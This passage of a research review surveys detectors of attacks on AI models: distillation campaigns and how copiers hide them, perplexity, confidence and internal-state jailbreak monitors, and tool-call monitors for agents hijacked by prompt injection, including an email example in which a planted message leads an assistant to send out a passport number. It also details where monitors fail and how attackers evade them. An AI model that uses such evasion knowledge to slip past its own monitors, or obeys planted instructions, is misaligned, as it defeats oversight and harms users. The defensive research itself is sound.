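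Those images came from research collections, where most pictures are unrelated. Real customers often send similar or identical images. A security camera may send a frame every second from an empty car park, a shop may photograph one shoe from six angles, and a faulty app may send the same picture repeatedly. A false-positive rate measured on unrelated images is therefore a poor guide to how often a detector would wrongly flag these customers.

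False matches also become more likely as the store of past queries grows. If two unrelated honest images match one time in a million, a query has about a 0.1% chance of matching something in a history of 1,000 queries. In a shared store of a million queries, the chance is 63%. An operator who wants to catch attackers with many accounts needs a shared store, but then has to require a much closer match to limit false alarms.

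### An attack that arrives only once

A stateful detector can't detect an attack prepared on another model. The attacker does all the searching elsewhere and sends only the finished image, which may not resemble any stored query. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot detect such attacks.

Transfer attacks succeed more often when the attacker's model is similar to the target. They usually worked in Carlini and Wagner's tests on MNIST but transferred poorly between deepfake detectors. Li and colleagues consider them less effective than attacks that query the target, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong label from a large model. Both teams suggest combining a stateful detector with adversarial training on examples made with other models.

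An attacker without a model similar to the target can try to make one by sending the target many queries and training an imitation on the answers. The attacker can then search for adversarial examples on the imitation, where the operator can't see the search. The copying queries may therefore be the operator's only chance to detect the attack.

### When the queries are meant to copy the model

Some methods of copying a model create new queries by slightly altering old ones, so a similarity detector can catch them. Hooda and colleagues cite SEAT, a stateful defence from 2021 that forced attackers to open as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

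Someone copying a language model usually wants varied examples, so even 10,000 of their programming questions may contain few near-duplicates. The monitor therefore has to look for signs that many queries come from one source. Developers call this copying distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Google Cloud reported such attacks on Google's own models during 2025.

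The most detailed account of what gave copiers away comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It reported these signs:

- a very large number of requests concentrated on a few skills, such as coding and the use of tools;
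- variations of one prompt arriving tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts;
- accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests in a coordinated rhythm;
- a sudden change of target, when MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

Few of these signs are visible in a single account. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 each, which a busy programmer could easily reach. If honest customers together send a certain prompt ten times a day, and a copier sends it 50 times a day from each of 200 accounts, the service receives the prompt about 1,000 times as often as usual, even though 50 requests from one customer are unremarkable.

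Copiers also try to hide the connection between accounts. One network that resold access to Claude ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers. Moonshot used several types of account, which made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation. Anthropic identified the companies using IP addresses, request metadata and information from other firms, so the content of the queries was only part of the evidence.

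Anthropic says it has built classifiers for distillation patterns, "behavioral fingerprinting" systems and tools that detect coordination between accounts. These extend stateful detection to language models, but on a different scale from *SafeDream*, which adds up risk within one conversation. Anthropic's February write-up gives no true-positive or false-positive rates for these systems and describes only the campaigns Anthropic caught. Those it missed may have looked different.

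In a joint advisory in September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against six companies, including the three that Anthropic had named. A Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

The agencies advise developers to compare how much customers use a subscription with what they pay, and to look for new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately. An ordinary customer would more often start slowly. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists other signs from the advisory, including thousands to millions of queries on a single topic and accounts with similar registration details.

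The NSA, CISA and FBI say the companies deliberately spread their requests over several providers. If a company copying a model splits a million queries equally among five providers, each receives only 200,000 and none can see the whole pattern. The agencies therefore want model developers, cloud companies and resellers to compare their records.

### Customers who look like copiers

Honest customers can produce many of the same patterns. A researcher testing a model may send thousands of questions on one subject, and a popular app may send the same opening instructions for every user. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) warns that the common methods of extracting a model's reasoning all have benign uses, which makes detection difficult. Distillation itself can be legitimate. Some developers, including OpenAI, sell tools for it (CNAS, 2026).

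Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) estimates from early evidence that new defences have cut the data copiers collect by around 90% to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) gives the classifiers' false-positive rate as below 0.1%, but says they can still block legitimate requests, which customers may have to pay for.

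The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers without telling them. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Unlike customers who get an error message, these customers would be unlikely to report the mistake, so the operator would also find it harder to measure how often the detector is wrong.

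## Do confidence and entropy reveal attacks on language models?

A jailbreak can succeed with a single prompt, so there may be no series of queries to compare. The operator can still examine the probabilities that the language model gives to each possible next token at every position in a text. Each position therefore has its own confidence and predictive entropy, whereas an image classifier produces only one of each per image.

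A language model's next-word probabilities measure how predictable the text is, not whether it is appropriate. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.99. It may give the next word an equally high probability halfway through instructions for a crime, because one step often makes the next predictable. A standard refusal is also highly predictable, so high confidence can accompany a good answer, a refusal or a harmful answer.

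Calibration doesn't help much in detecting jailbreaks, because it measures how well a model's confidence matches the correctness of its answers. An image classifier that is tricked into labelling a cat "dog" is wrong, but a jailbroken model may answer a forbidden question correctly. A monitor has to look for other signs of the attack, such as odd wording in the prompt, uncertainty in the first words of the reply or unusual activity inside the model.

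### Perplexity catches gibberish

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is to a language model:

PPL = exp(−(1/n) Σ_t ln P(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}))

Here n is the number of tokens, and P is the probability the model assigns to each token given the tokens before it. If four tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, their product is 0.01 and the perplexity is 0.01^(−1/4), or about 3.2. If each has a probability of 0.001, the perplexity is 1,000.

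This works well against GCG, a 2023 attack that uses an algorithm to find a string of characters that makes a model comply with a harmful request. The algorithm doesn't select for readability, so most of the strings are gibberish. *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) cites an earlier finding that nearly 90% of GCG strings have a perplexity above 1,000.

Ordinary text around a gibberish string can hide it from a perplexity filter. Suppose 20 tokens of normal text with a perplexity of 20 come before 20 tokens of gibberish with a perplexity of 5,000. The perplexity of the whole prompt is √(20 × 5,000), or about 316, which is below a threshold of 1,000. A windowed filter avoids this by scoring short stretches of text separately and using the highest score.

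*Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023) tested both the plain filter and the windowed one, with windows of ten tokens for the latter. Both caught every prompt that contained an algorithm-generated string and let through every harmful request without one. The windowed filter was certain to let those requests through, because its threshold was set at the highest score among them. When the attack was also optimized for low perplexity, it almost always evaded the plain filter but evaded the windowed one only 20% of the time.

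Fluent jailbreaks use ordinary sentences with ordinary perplexity, and may present the request as role-play or as a hypothetical question. Pratap and colleagues collected 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. Although the prompts weren't designed to evade the perplexity filter, it flagged none of the 3,000 trials, including the 346 in which the jailbreak succeeded.

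An attacker can also spread a request over several turns, each of which looks harmless. Pratap and colleagues tested a CUSUM monitor on such conversations, and it missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

### Confidence in the first token

The start of a reply may be more informative than the prompt. Some jailbreaks set a model's safety training against its training to follow instructions, and others use a form that the safety training didn't cover, such as a cipher. Either could leave the model unsure how to begin. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!*, built a detector on this idea:

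1. Put a short instruction, such as "You are a good Assistant", before the user's prompt.
2. Divide the model's raw scores for the first token of the reply by a temperature τ, and turn them into probabilities.
3. Flag the prompt if the highest probability is below a threshold.

The added instruction tends to raise confidence more for harmless prompts than for jailbreaks, perhaps because jailbreaks draw the model's attention away from the instruction.

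Temperature can change which of two prompts has the higher confidence. Suppose the possible first tokens have raw scores of 10, 9 and 1 for one prompt, and 10, 8 and 8 for another. At a temperature of 1, the highest probability is 0.73 for the first prompt and 0.79 for the second, so the second has the higher confidence. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.58, so the first prompt has the higher confidence. The researchers used training data to choose the temperature that best separated attacks from harmless prompts, so an operator would need examples of attacks to do the same.

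They tested the detector on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the open models Llama 2, Vicuna and Guanaco. The attacks included AutoDAN (which evolves readable prompts automatically), Cipher (which encodes the request) and 28 handwritten methods. One rival detector, GradSafe, compares the gradients a prompt produces in the model with those from known safe and unsafe prompts. The table gives some of the AUROC scores. Both confidence columns use the chosen temperature.

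| Attack and model | Perplexity | GradSafe | Confidence, no instruction | Confidence, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN, Llama 2 7B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 7B | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| AutoDAN, Vicuna 13B | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.94 |
| AutoDAN, Guanaco 13B | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Cipher, Llama 2 7B | 0.01 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Cipher, Vicuna 13B | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.89 |

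Without the instruction, AutoDAN made Vicuna more confident than harmless prompts did, much as attacks on images made CLIP more certain. The instruction corrected most of this. On Vicuna 7B, the instruction alone raised the AUROC from 0.16 to 0.79, while temperature alone raised it only to 0.17.

Perplexity also ranked Cipher prompts as less suspicious than ordinary ones, because their fixed format makes them more predictable. A filter that flagged low perplexity would catch them but would do worse than guessing on AutoDAN.

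The detector adds almost no processing time. Llama 2 took 394 seconds to process a set of prompts without a detector, 396 seconds with this one, and 1,568 seconds with SmoothLLM, which runs several altered copies of each prompt. The detector needs only token probabilities, so Chen and colleagues could also run it on ChatGPT 3.5 through OpenAI's ordinary interface.

It failed against an adaptive attacker with full access to Vicuna 7B, and its AUROC fell to 0.48. Attacks that the researchers prepared on Llama 2 or Guanaco and then sent to Vicuna were still easy to detect, with an AUROC of about 0.9. But Vicuna is an open model, so an attacker could download it and prepare attacks on it directly.

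### The path of entropy through a prompt

Other monitors look inside the model while it reads the prompt. Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the hidden state of an earlier layer. This gives a rough prediction of the next token before the later layers have run:

p_t⁽ˡ⁾ = softmax(W h_t⁽ˡ⁾)

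Here h_t⁽ˡ⁾ is the hidden state of layer l at token t, and W is the matrix that normally turns the final layer's hidden state into a score for each possible next token. Computing the entropy of p_t⁽ˡ⁾ at each token gives a sequence of values across the prompt.

The researchers' most successful measure on two of their three models was monotonicity, the share of steps in which entropy moves in the direction typical of harmful prompts. If the entropies at five tokens are 6, 5, 5.5, 4 and 3, and the typical direction is down, three of the four steps go down, so the monotonicity is 0.75. The average entropy is 4.7 regardless of the order of the values, so it can't capture this trend.

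At a layer a little over two thirds of the way through the network, monotonicity had an average AUROC of 0.94 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, and 0.76 on Gemma-7B. The trend typically went down on Llama and Qwen but up on Gemma, so an operator has to find the direction for each model. The final layer can be much less informative. On Gemma, the AUROC of a related measure of trend fell from 0.80 at the intermediate layer to 0.46 at the last.

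These scores don't show that the method detects successful jailbreaks. The harmful requests came from three benchmarks, and Nikolenko and colleagues didn't check whether the models complied. They also didn't compare the method with perplexity or with simple features such as a prompt's length or topic, which might explain part of the difference.

The choice of harmless prompts had an even larger effect. The high scores came from comparisons with ordinary chat prompts and the harmless part of a jailbreak collection. When the researchers used harmless prompts written to resemble harmful ones, the average AUROC fell to 0.35, 0.35 and 0.44. They conclude that the signal reflects how a prompt is constructed, not whether its meaning is harmful. A detector that relies on this signal could therefore raise many false alarms on prompts from novelists or safety researchers.

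### Fingerprints from layer to layer

Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, tried to detect backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections with one score. They reasoned that a model's hidden state normally changes smoothly from layer to layer, and that an attack causes unusual jumps. For the last token of the prompt, they compute the change between neighbouring layers and compare it with the changes on clean prompts:

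δ_l = h_{l+1} − h_l

s_l = ‖(δ_l − μ_l) / σ_l‖

Here μ_l and σ_l are the mean and standard deviation of each component of the change on clean prompts. Dividing by σ_l gives more weight to components that normally vary little. If one component is usually 2 ± 0.1, a value of 2.5 is five standard deviations from the mean. If another is usually 0 ± 10, a value of 15 is 1.5 standard deviations away, although its raw difference from the mean is 30 times as large.

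The monitor then combines the scores from all the layers, accounting for how scores in neighbouring layers often rise and fall together. It needs 200 clean examples to set its threshold, but no examples of attacks. It produces its result before the model generates its first token and slows the model by less than 0.1%.

The researchers tested the monitor on Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5. They tested it against backdoors in 56 combinations of model, task and attack. With the monitor in place, backdoors succeeded on average 0.7% of the time on Gemma and 0.9% on the smaller Qwen. With CleanGen, a defence that needs a clean reference model, the rates were 12.3% and 3.7%.

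On Llama, the average was 9.4%, or 4.2% excluding one model that behaved as if triggered even on clean inputs. CleanGen did better there, at 1.3%.

The monitor detected 92% to 100% of template-based role-play jailbreaks, 65.5% to 99% of GCG jailbreaks and 62% to 100% of softer role-play jailbreaks. It flagged every prompt injection written as text in both the email assistant and the coding assistant tested. Detection was less reliable when the injection was malicious code hidden in material for the coding assistant, probably because code doesn't look out of place there. Rates for these injections ranged from 43% on Llama to 100% on the larger Qwen.

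Jailbreaks caused the largest jumps in early layers, prompt injections in middle layers and backdoors mostly in later ones, which is a good reason to monitor all the layers. Monitoring them all also made evasion harder. An attacker who trained a backdoor to evade the full monitor succeeded 76.5% of the time with one type of trigger, but only 16.5% and 4% with two others. The same kind of training completely defeated a monitor that used a single layer.

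The main weakness is false alarms. Min and colleagues aimed for a false alarm rate of 10%, which is already high, but the monitor flagged 12% to 22% of clean inputs. If it flagged 15% of clean inputs and one input in 1,000 were an attack, fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real, even if it caught every attack. A threshold set on general instructions also didn't carry over to email or coding, so an operator would need clean examples from each use.

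Information from individual layers may also help block an attack. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) used it in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* to choose which layers to skip for each prompt. On a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety training, this blocked 78% of jailbreak attempts and preserved normal behaviour on 94% of harmless prompts.

### Six signals on the same prompts

These studies used different prompts and models, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TERM*, compared six signals on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, using the same 650 jailbreak and 550 harmless prompts for each model. The harmless prompts came from tests of whether models refuse too much, which contain questions that sound dangerous but aren't.

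Four of the signals use attention entropy. When a language model processes a token, it gives each earlier token a weight for how much it should influence the result. Attention entropy measures how widely these weights are spread, so it can change even when the model's confidence in the next word does not.

The researchers set each threshold to flag at most 5% of the harmless prompts used for calibration, then tested it on other prompts. The table gives the share of jailbreak prompts each signal had flagged by the first, fourth and 32nd token of the reply, averaged over seven attacks and three models.

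| Signal | Token 1 | Token 4 | Token 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running average based on attention entropy | 41.8% | 64.9% | 77.3% |
| Attention entropy | 36.0% | 45.5% | 75.1% |
| Attention entropy compared with its recent level | 0.0% | 39.9% | 43.6% |
| Next-token entropy | 4.9% | 8.2% | 16.0% |
| Next-token confidence | 2.7% | 4.9% | 14.8% |
| Size of change in attention entropy since the prompt | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.4% |

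Ordinary next-token confidence and entropy did poorly. The test may have been especially hard for these measures because the harmless prompts also touched on sensitive subjects, but real users also ask about such subjects.

No single signal was best for every attack and model. On Qwen and Gemma, attention entropy detected many role-play and foreign-language jailbreaks early. Comparing attention entropy with its recent level detected encoded prompts quickly on all three models.

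The running average caught almost nothing in its original form, which flagged only high values. It became the best signal in the table only after the researchers adjusted which direction of change counted as suspicious.

Dang and colleagues also found that attention entropy separated harmful requests almost perfectly from school mathematics problems at the best layers. When they compared harmful requests with general harmless instructions instead, the AUROC was close to 0.5 in many layers. The first result may therefore reflect the difference in subject matter rather than harmfulness.

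### A threshold that fails on real users

An operator who tests a monitor on tidy prompts may badly underestimate its false alarms. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested this with windowed perplexity and four detectors that look inside the model:

- MTK finds the reference prompts closest to a new prompt at each layer, records how harmful and harmless ones are mixed among them, and flags unusual patterns.
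- GradSafe compares gradients, as in the first-token study.
- HiddenDetect looks in the hidden states for signals related to refusal.
- A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to separate the hidden states of harmful and harmless prompts.

They ran all five on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B. They set each threshold to flag 5% of 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from ToxicChat, which real users had sent to a chatbot. The table gives the false-positive rates on the ToxicChat prompts.

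| Detector | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 23.6% | 11.6% | 27.2% | 25.2% |
| Linear probe | 19.8% | 12.4% | 16.6% | 16.4% |
| GradSafe | 7.8% | 11.0% | 30.4% | 26.0% |
| HiddenDetect | 7.8% | 6.8% | 2.6% | 9.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 16.2% | 12.2% | 13.8% | 17.4% |

With only 200 prompts to set the threshold, chance could raise the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 9%, but most of the rates were higher than that. MTK produced fewer false alarms when its threshold was set on the same number of real prompts, so the type of prompt mattered more than the sample size. For MTK and the probe, one reason is that the harmless examples used to build them also included Dolly prompts. New Dolly prompts therefore looked especially normal, and the threshold was too low for other people's prompts.

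A second collection of real conversations, WildChat, gave a similar result. The false-positive rate exceeded 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model.

Setting the threshold on real prompts reduced both false alarms and the number of attacks caught. On Llama-2, MTK's false-positive rate fell from almost a quarter to 5.4%, but its average detection rate also fell, from 96.5% to 57.0%.

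### What the average detection rate hides

The remaining detection rate varied widely between types of jailbreak. The next table shows MTK's results with the threshold set on real prompts to allow a 5% false alarm rate.

| Jailbreak family | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAA (adds a string to the prompt) | 11% | 0.2% | 100% | 3% |
| nanoGCG (adds a string to the prompt) | 43% | 95% | 88% | 92% |
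| Zulu (translates the request) | 3% | 75% | 69% | 11% |
| AutoDAN (evolves a template) | 94% | 96% | 11% | 74% |
| DrAttack (splits the request into parts) | 58% | 86% | 12% | 79% |
| IJP (prompts found in public use) | 96% | 94% | 94% | 73% |
| JailJudge (benchmark prompts) | 55% | 88% | 55% | 51% |
| PAIR (another model refines the prompt) | 77% | 83% | 91% | 73% |
| TAP (another model refines the prompt) | 80% | 92% | 82% | 82% |
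| PAP (persuasion, written by GPT-3.5) | 74% | 68% | 37% | 53% |
| PAP (persuasion, written by GPT-4) | 68% | 73% | 59% | 48% |
| PAP (persuasion, written by Llama-2) | 24% | 41% | 32% | 27% |
| Average | 57% | 74% | 61% | 55% |

The three persuasion families contain only 19 to 44 prompts each, so their rates are less certain.

Many of these gaps did not show up in AUROC. On Llama-2, AUROC was 0.94 for SAA, although MTK caught only 11% of those prompts at a 5.4% false-alarm rate. The prompts' scores were clustered just below the threshold, so allowing 7.6% false alarms raised detection to 100%. A small change in traffic or calibration could therefore determine whether an operator detects nearly all of these attacks or very few.

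The string that SAA adds also hid the harmful request from the detector. The researchers tested 850 different requests with and without the string. On Llama-2, MTK caught 11% with it and 94% without it. Windowed perplexity caught every SAA prompt on three of the four models, even when false alarms were limited to 1%. But over all twelve families, it caught only 12% to 25% with a 5% limit.

The other internal detectors had similar gaps. In 11 of the 16 combinations of internal detector and model, at least one sizeable family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20%. With false alarms limited to 1%, no internal detector caught more than 41.6% on average. If one prompt in 1,000 were a jailbreak, only about 4% of the alarms from a detector with those rates would be correct.

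Changing MTK's reference prompts could improve detection of one attack family but weaken detection of others. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of its 800 harmful references with prompts resembling SAA. On Llama-3, this raised SAA detection from 0.2% to 100%, while the average for the other families fell from 79% to 73%. On Mistral, SAA detection fell from 44% to 32% and the average for the others fell from 47% to 10%.

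Even redrawing the references at random could change the detection rate for SAA prompts on Mistral from 0% to 100%. The median over 50 runs was 30%, so the 100% in the table is partly luck. An operator should repeat a test with several reference sets before relying on the result.

All these rates count attack prompts, not harm prevented. The researchers checked 40 replies that an automatic judge had marked as harmful, and only three gave usable help with something harmful. A missed prompt may do no damage, because the model may refuse it or give a useless answer.

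### Evidence from larger and newer models

Most of these tests used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, several of them from 2023 or 2024. Most also used attackers who didn't know about the detector. Tehabsim and colleagues left adaptive attacks out of their study but cited earlier work in which attackers evaded monitors of a model's internal states.

Developers of current models have put more effort into trained probes than into plain confidence or entropy. A probe is trained on labelled attacks, while confidence and entropy checks look for any unusual reading. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Beam-501B, Reflection AI's model with about 501 billion parameters. The probe reads the model's internal states at every token and retains information from earlier in the conversation, so it can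 raise an alarm partway through a reply.

The researchers trained the probe on more than a million labelled excerpts from conversations in which an agent carried out computer security tasks. They set the threshold to flag at most 5% of a set of difficult but harmless conversations. The probe then caught 93.1% of harmful excerpts, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used another language model, Kimi K3, to read the text. Running the probe on an additional graphics processor slowed Beam's output by only 0.6%.

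The detection rate counts pieces, while the false-alarm limit counts whole conversations. If the probe also caught 93% of harmful conversations, and one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, fewer than 2% of its alarms would be real at a 5% false-positive rate. Ordinary conversations might set off fewer alarms than the difficult ones used to choose the threshold.

Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that the security company Gray Swan had adapted to Beam. They estimate that the probe would have cut the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. The estimate counts an attack as blocked if the alarm came by the end of the reply, which could be too late if the user had already read most of it. It also relies on replayed attacks, which can't adapt to the probe.

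A trained probe still needs to be tested on realistic traffic. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that probes trained on short inputs failed to generalise to long ones. An operator whose users paste in whole reports or code repositories would need to include such inputs in both the training data and the tests.

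## Does a hijacked agent behave differently enough to be noticed?

A hijacked agent usually has to act through its tools, whereas a jailbreak may produce only text. The agent's language model writes a tool call, other software runs it, and the output goes back to the model for its next step. An operator can log every call and look for ones that don't fit the user's request.

### How an email summary becomes a data transfer

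He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, give the example of a user who asks an email assistant to summarise the day's unread messages and draft a reply to each. One message comes from an attacker and tells the assistant to forward the user's passport number to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the emails as one stream of text, so it may follow the attacker's instruction too. The log might look like this:

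| Step | Tool | Arguments | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read inbox | Unread, today | Six emails, one with the planted instruction |
| 2 | Search files | "passport" | The user's passport number |
| 3 | Send email | Outside address, passport number | Sent |
| 4 | Save draft | Reply to a colleague | Saved |

Researchers call such a log a trace and write it as a sequence of steps:

τ = (s₁, …, s_m), where s_t = (a_t, u_t, o_t)

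Here a_t is the tool, u_t the arguments and o_t the output. Steps 2 and 3 use tools that the task doesn't need, so a monitor could flag them from the tool names alone. If the user had asked the assistant to send the replies, sending email would be normal, and only the recipient and content would look wrong. He et al. think attacks that change only the arguments are harder to stop, because limiting the agent to the tools it needs doesn't help.

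Similar attacks have worked on real products. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (Kale and Vishwanath, 2026) cites two examples. In one, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot leak internal data to an attacker without the user clicking anything. In the other, a message on the software site GitHub made an agent publish data from its user's private repositories.

But many planted instructions fail. In Kale and Vishwanath's own tests on six open models, agents carried out the attacker's task in 9% to 30% of runs. A monitor that detects planted instructions will therefore raise many alarms about agents that ignored them.

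### Rules learned from normal sessions

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *TraceAegis*, learn rules from logs of normal sessions and flag sessions that break them. One of their examples is a clinic assistant that looks up a patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then calls a tool for the right department. The method has four steps:

1. **Sort the tools into levels.** Symptom lookup always comes first and analysis second. The departments share the third level because the assistant may call them in any order.
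2. **Split each trace into short units** that run down the levels, such as lookup, analysis, orthopaedics.
3. **Summarise the arguments.** If knee pain and arm pain both led to orthopaedics in normal sessions, a language model writes a rule that lists both as reasons for going there.
4. **Check new traces.** The monitor raises an alarm if the order is new, or if the arguments break a rule, as when foot pain leads to the ear, nose and throat department.

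DeepSeek-V3 caught 96.3% of abnormal clinic traces with TraceAegis's rules and 77.7% without them. The reported figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3% with the rules, so if 2% of sessions were abnormal, about 37% of alarms would be real. With the smaller Gemma-3-27B, the false-positive rate would be about 36%.

Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, on an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities in five fixed steps. TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 staged attacks on the sequence of calls. In one, the agent wrote its report before it had run the code it was reporting on. Each call looked normal by itself, but the order was wrong. This kind of check should work less well on a general assistant, which has no fixed order to compare with.

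New traces can also add permitted orderings to the learned structure but never remove them, so a hijacked session mistakenly included in the normal examples could make its pattern permanently acceptable.

Sequence models learn from examples, without explicit rules. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) uses a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to read the agent's logged steps in order. It needs only the log, so it also works for agents built on closed models.

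### A shift of task inside the model

An operator who runs the model can look for signs of a new task before the agent makes a call. Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Get my drift?*, record the model's internal state after it reads the user's request, and again after it reads the request together with the retrieved text. They then subtract one from the other:

change = Act(request + text) − Act(request)

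Act is the model's hidden state at the last token. Unlike an ordinary document, which adds only information, a planted instruction also adds a task, and this should change Act recognisably. A simple classifier of these changes had an AUROC of at least 0.99 on each of six models from 2024 or earlier. Its AUROC was 0.934 on a harder private collection that included long documents and several languages, and rose to 0.989 after retraining.

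The change was about as large when the model ignored the instruction as when it obeyed, so the method detects planted instructions rather than hijacked agents. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers have also evaded detectors of this kind.

Kale and Vishwanath found that classifiers of an agent's internal states can get high scores by picking up on conversation position and text length rather than the attack. They used AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, Slack and office tasks. The usual test compares moments when an agent has just read a planted instruction with other moments in the same attacked sessions. The two groups also differ in how far the conversation has gone and how much text the agent has read. A classifier given only seven numbers describing position and length reached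 an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98.

The researchers then built fairer comparisons. A "clean twin" is the same moment in the same task without the attack, and a "look-alike" is a harmless notice in the attack's formatting. They trained one classifier in the usual way and another with clean twins and look-alikes among its harmless examples. The table gives the share of cases each classifier flagged, as a median across the six models.

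| Case | Usual training | With twins and look-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 80% | 17% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 98% | 11% |
| Harmless instructions meant for a person | 90% | 33% |
| Attacks in plain text | 98% | 96% |
| Clean twins, new applications | 70% | 6% |
| Attacks in plain text, new applications | 95% | 58% |

Better training data removed most of the false alarms, but the classifier also missed many more attacks in applications it hadn't seen. The position problem should affect Abdelnabi and colleagues' method less, because their method compares two states from the same conversation.

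*When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a similar problem in agents that operate a computer. A classifier of internal states detected instructions planted on the screen with an AUROC of 0.998, but further tests suggested that it might be responding to the amount or style of text. The AUROC was 0.705 and 0.771 for instructions planted in two other ways, and catching 95% of those attacks would have meant flagging 75% and 84% of clean cases, respectively. These figures are rough because the test set had only 20 sessions.

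Some internal signals track whether an attack succeeds. *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (Gupta and Tembey, 2026) compared five methods on the same prompts. PIShield, a classifier trained to recognise planted instructions, detected failed attacks on a Qwen model with an AUROC of 0.898 but successful ones with only 0.637. Attention Tracker, which measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction, did better on successful attacks (0.949) than on failed ones (0.691). A model has to use the planted text to obey it, so measuring attention comes closer to measuring the hijack itself.

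### Does the call depend on the user's request?

Another approach is to change what the agent reads and see whether it still makes the same call. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, replace the user's request:

1. The agent proposes a tool call, but the monitor holds it back.
2. The monitor runs the model again on the same tool outputs, with a neutral request to summarise the text and carry out any instructions in it.
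3. It compares the proposed call with all the calls from the neutral runs so far. If the similarity to any of them is above 0.8, it stops the agent.

In the email example, the neutral run leaves out the user's request to draft replies. The agent may still try to send the passport number, because the email contains that instruction. If the agent makes this call in both runs, the call probably didn't come from the user's request.

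With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, MELON cut the average success rate of attacks from 16.1% to 0.24%. It roughly doubled the number of model calls, and the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell from 80% to 68%.

MELON flagged 9 of 97 harmless tasks, a false-positive rate of 9.3%. In all nine, the user had told the agent to follow outside instructions, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues count these as real security risks because nobody had checked the instructions. A user who wrote the list would probably consider the warning a false alarm. MELON also can't detect attacks that need no tool, such as those that make the agent recommend an expensive product. These accounted for 73% of the 66 missed attacks the researchers examined.

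AttriGuard, the defence He and colleagues built, keeps the user's request and instead weakens any commands in the outside text. The agent should still make tool calls that serve the request, but not those that depend on a planted command. No standard attack succeeded in the tests, and the agent completed only about 3% fewer ordinary tasks, again at roughly twice the cost. Adaptive attackers succeeded 6.6% of the time on Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82.0% against the other defences tested. The study excludes attacks that need no tool and cases where the user leaves the whole decision to outside text.

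*CausalArmor* (2026) applies leave-one-out attribution, which earlier sections used for pixels and payment features, to whole pieces of text. Suppose the agent gives a 0.90 probability to sending the passport number. Removing the user's request lowers the probability only to 0.85, but removing the planted email lowers it to 0.02, so the email is mainly responsible for the action. To save computation on harmless sessions, CausalArmor makes this check only before sensitive actions, and cleans the outside text only when part of it influences the action more than the request does.

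### What eleven evaluations left out

Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces, including TraceAegis and DriftNet. None varied the share of attacks, six had no test on a second benchmark or source of data, and only one tested adaptive attackers. The researchers then tested several detectors themselves on two benchmarks:

- **AgentDrift** has 12,536 artificial sessions from email, banking, web, coding and medical agents. Its 103 tools don't overlap between these areas.
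- **AgentDojo** supplied recorded sessions from five commercial models, 2,294 of them hijacked and 392 harmless.

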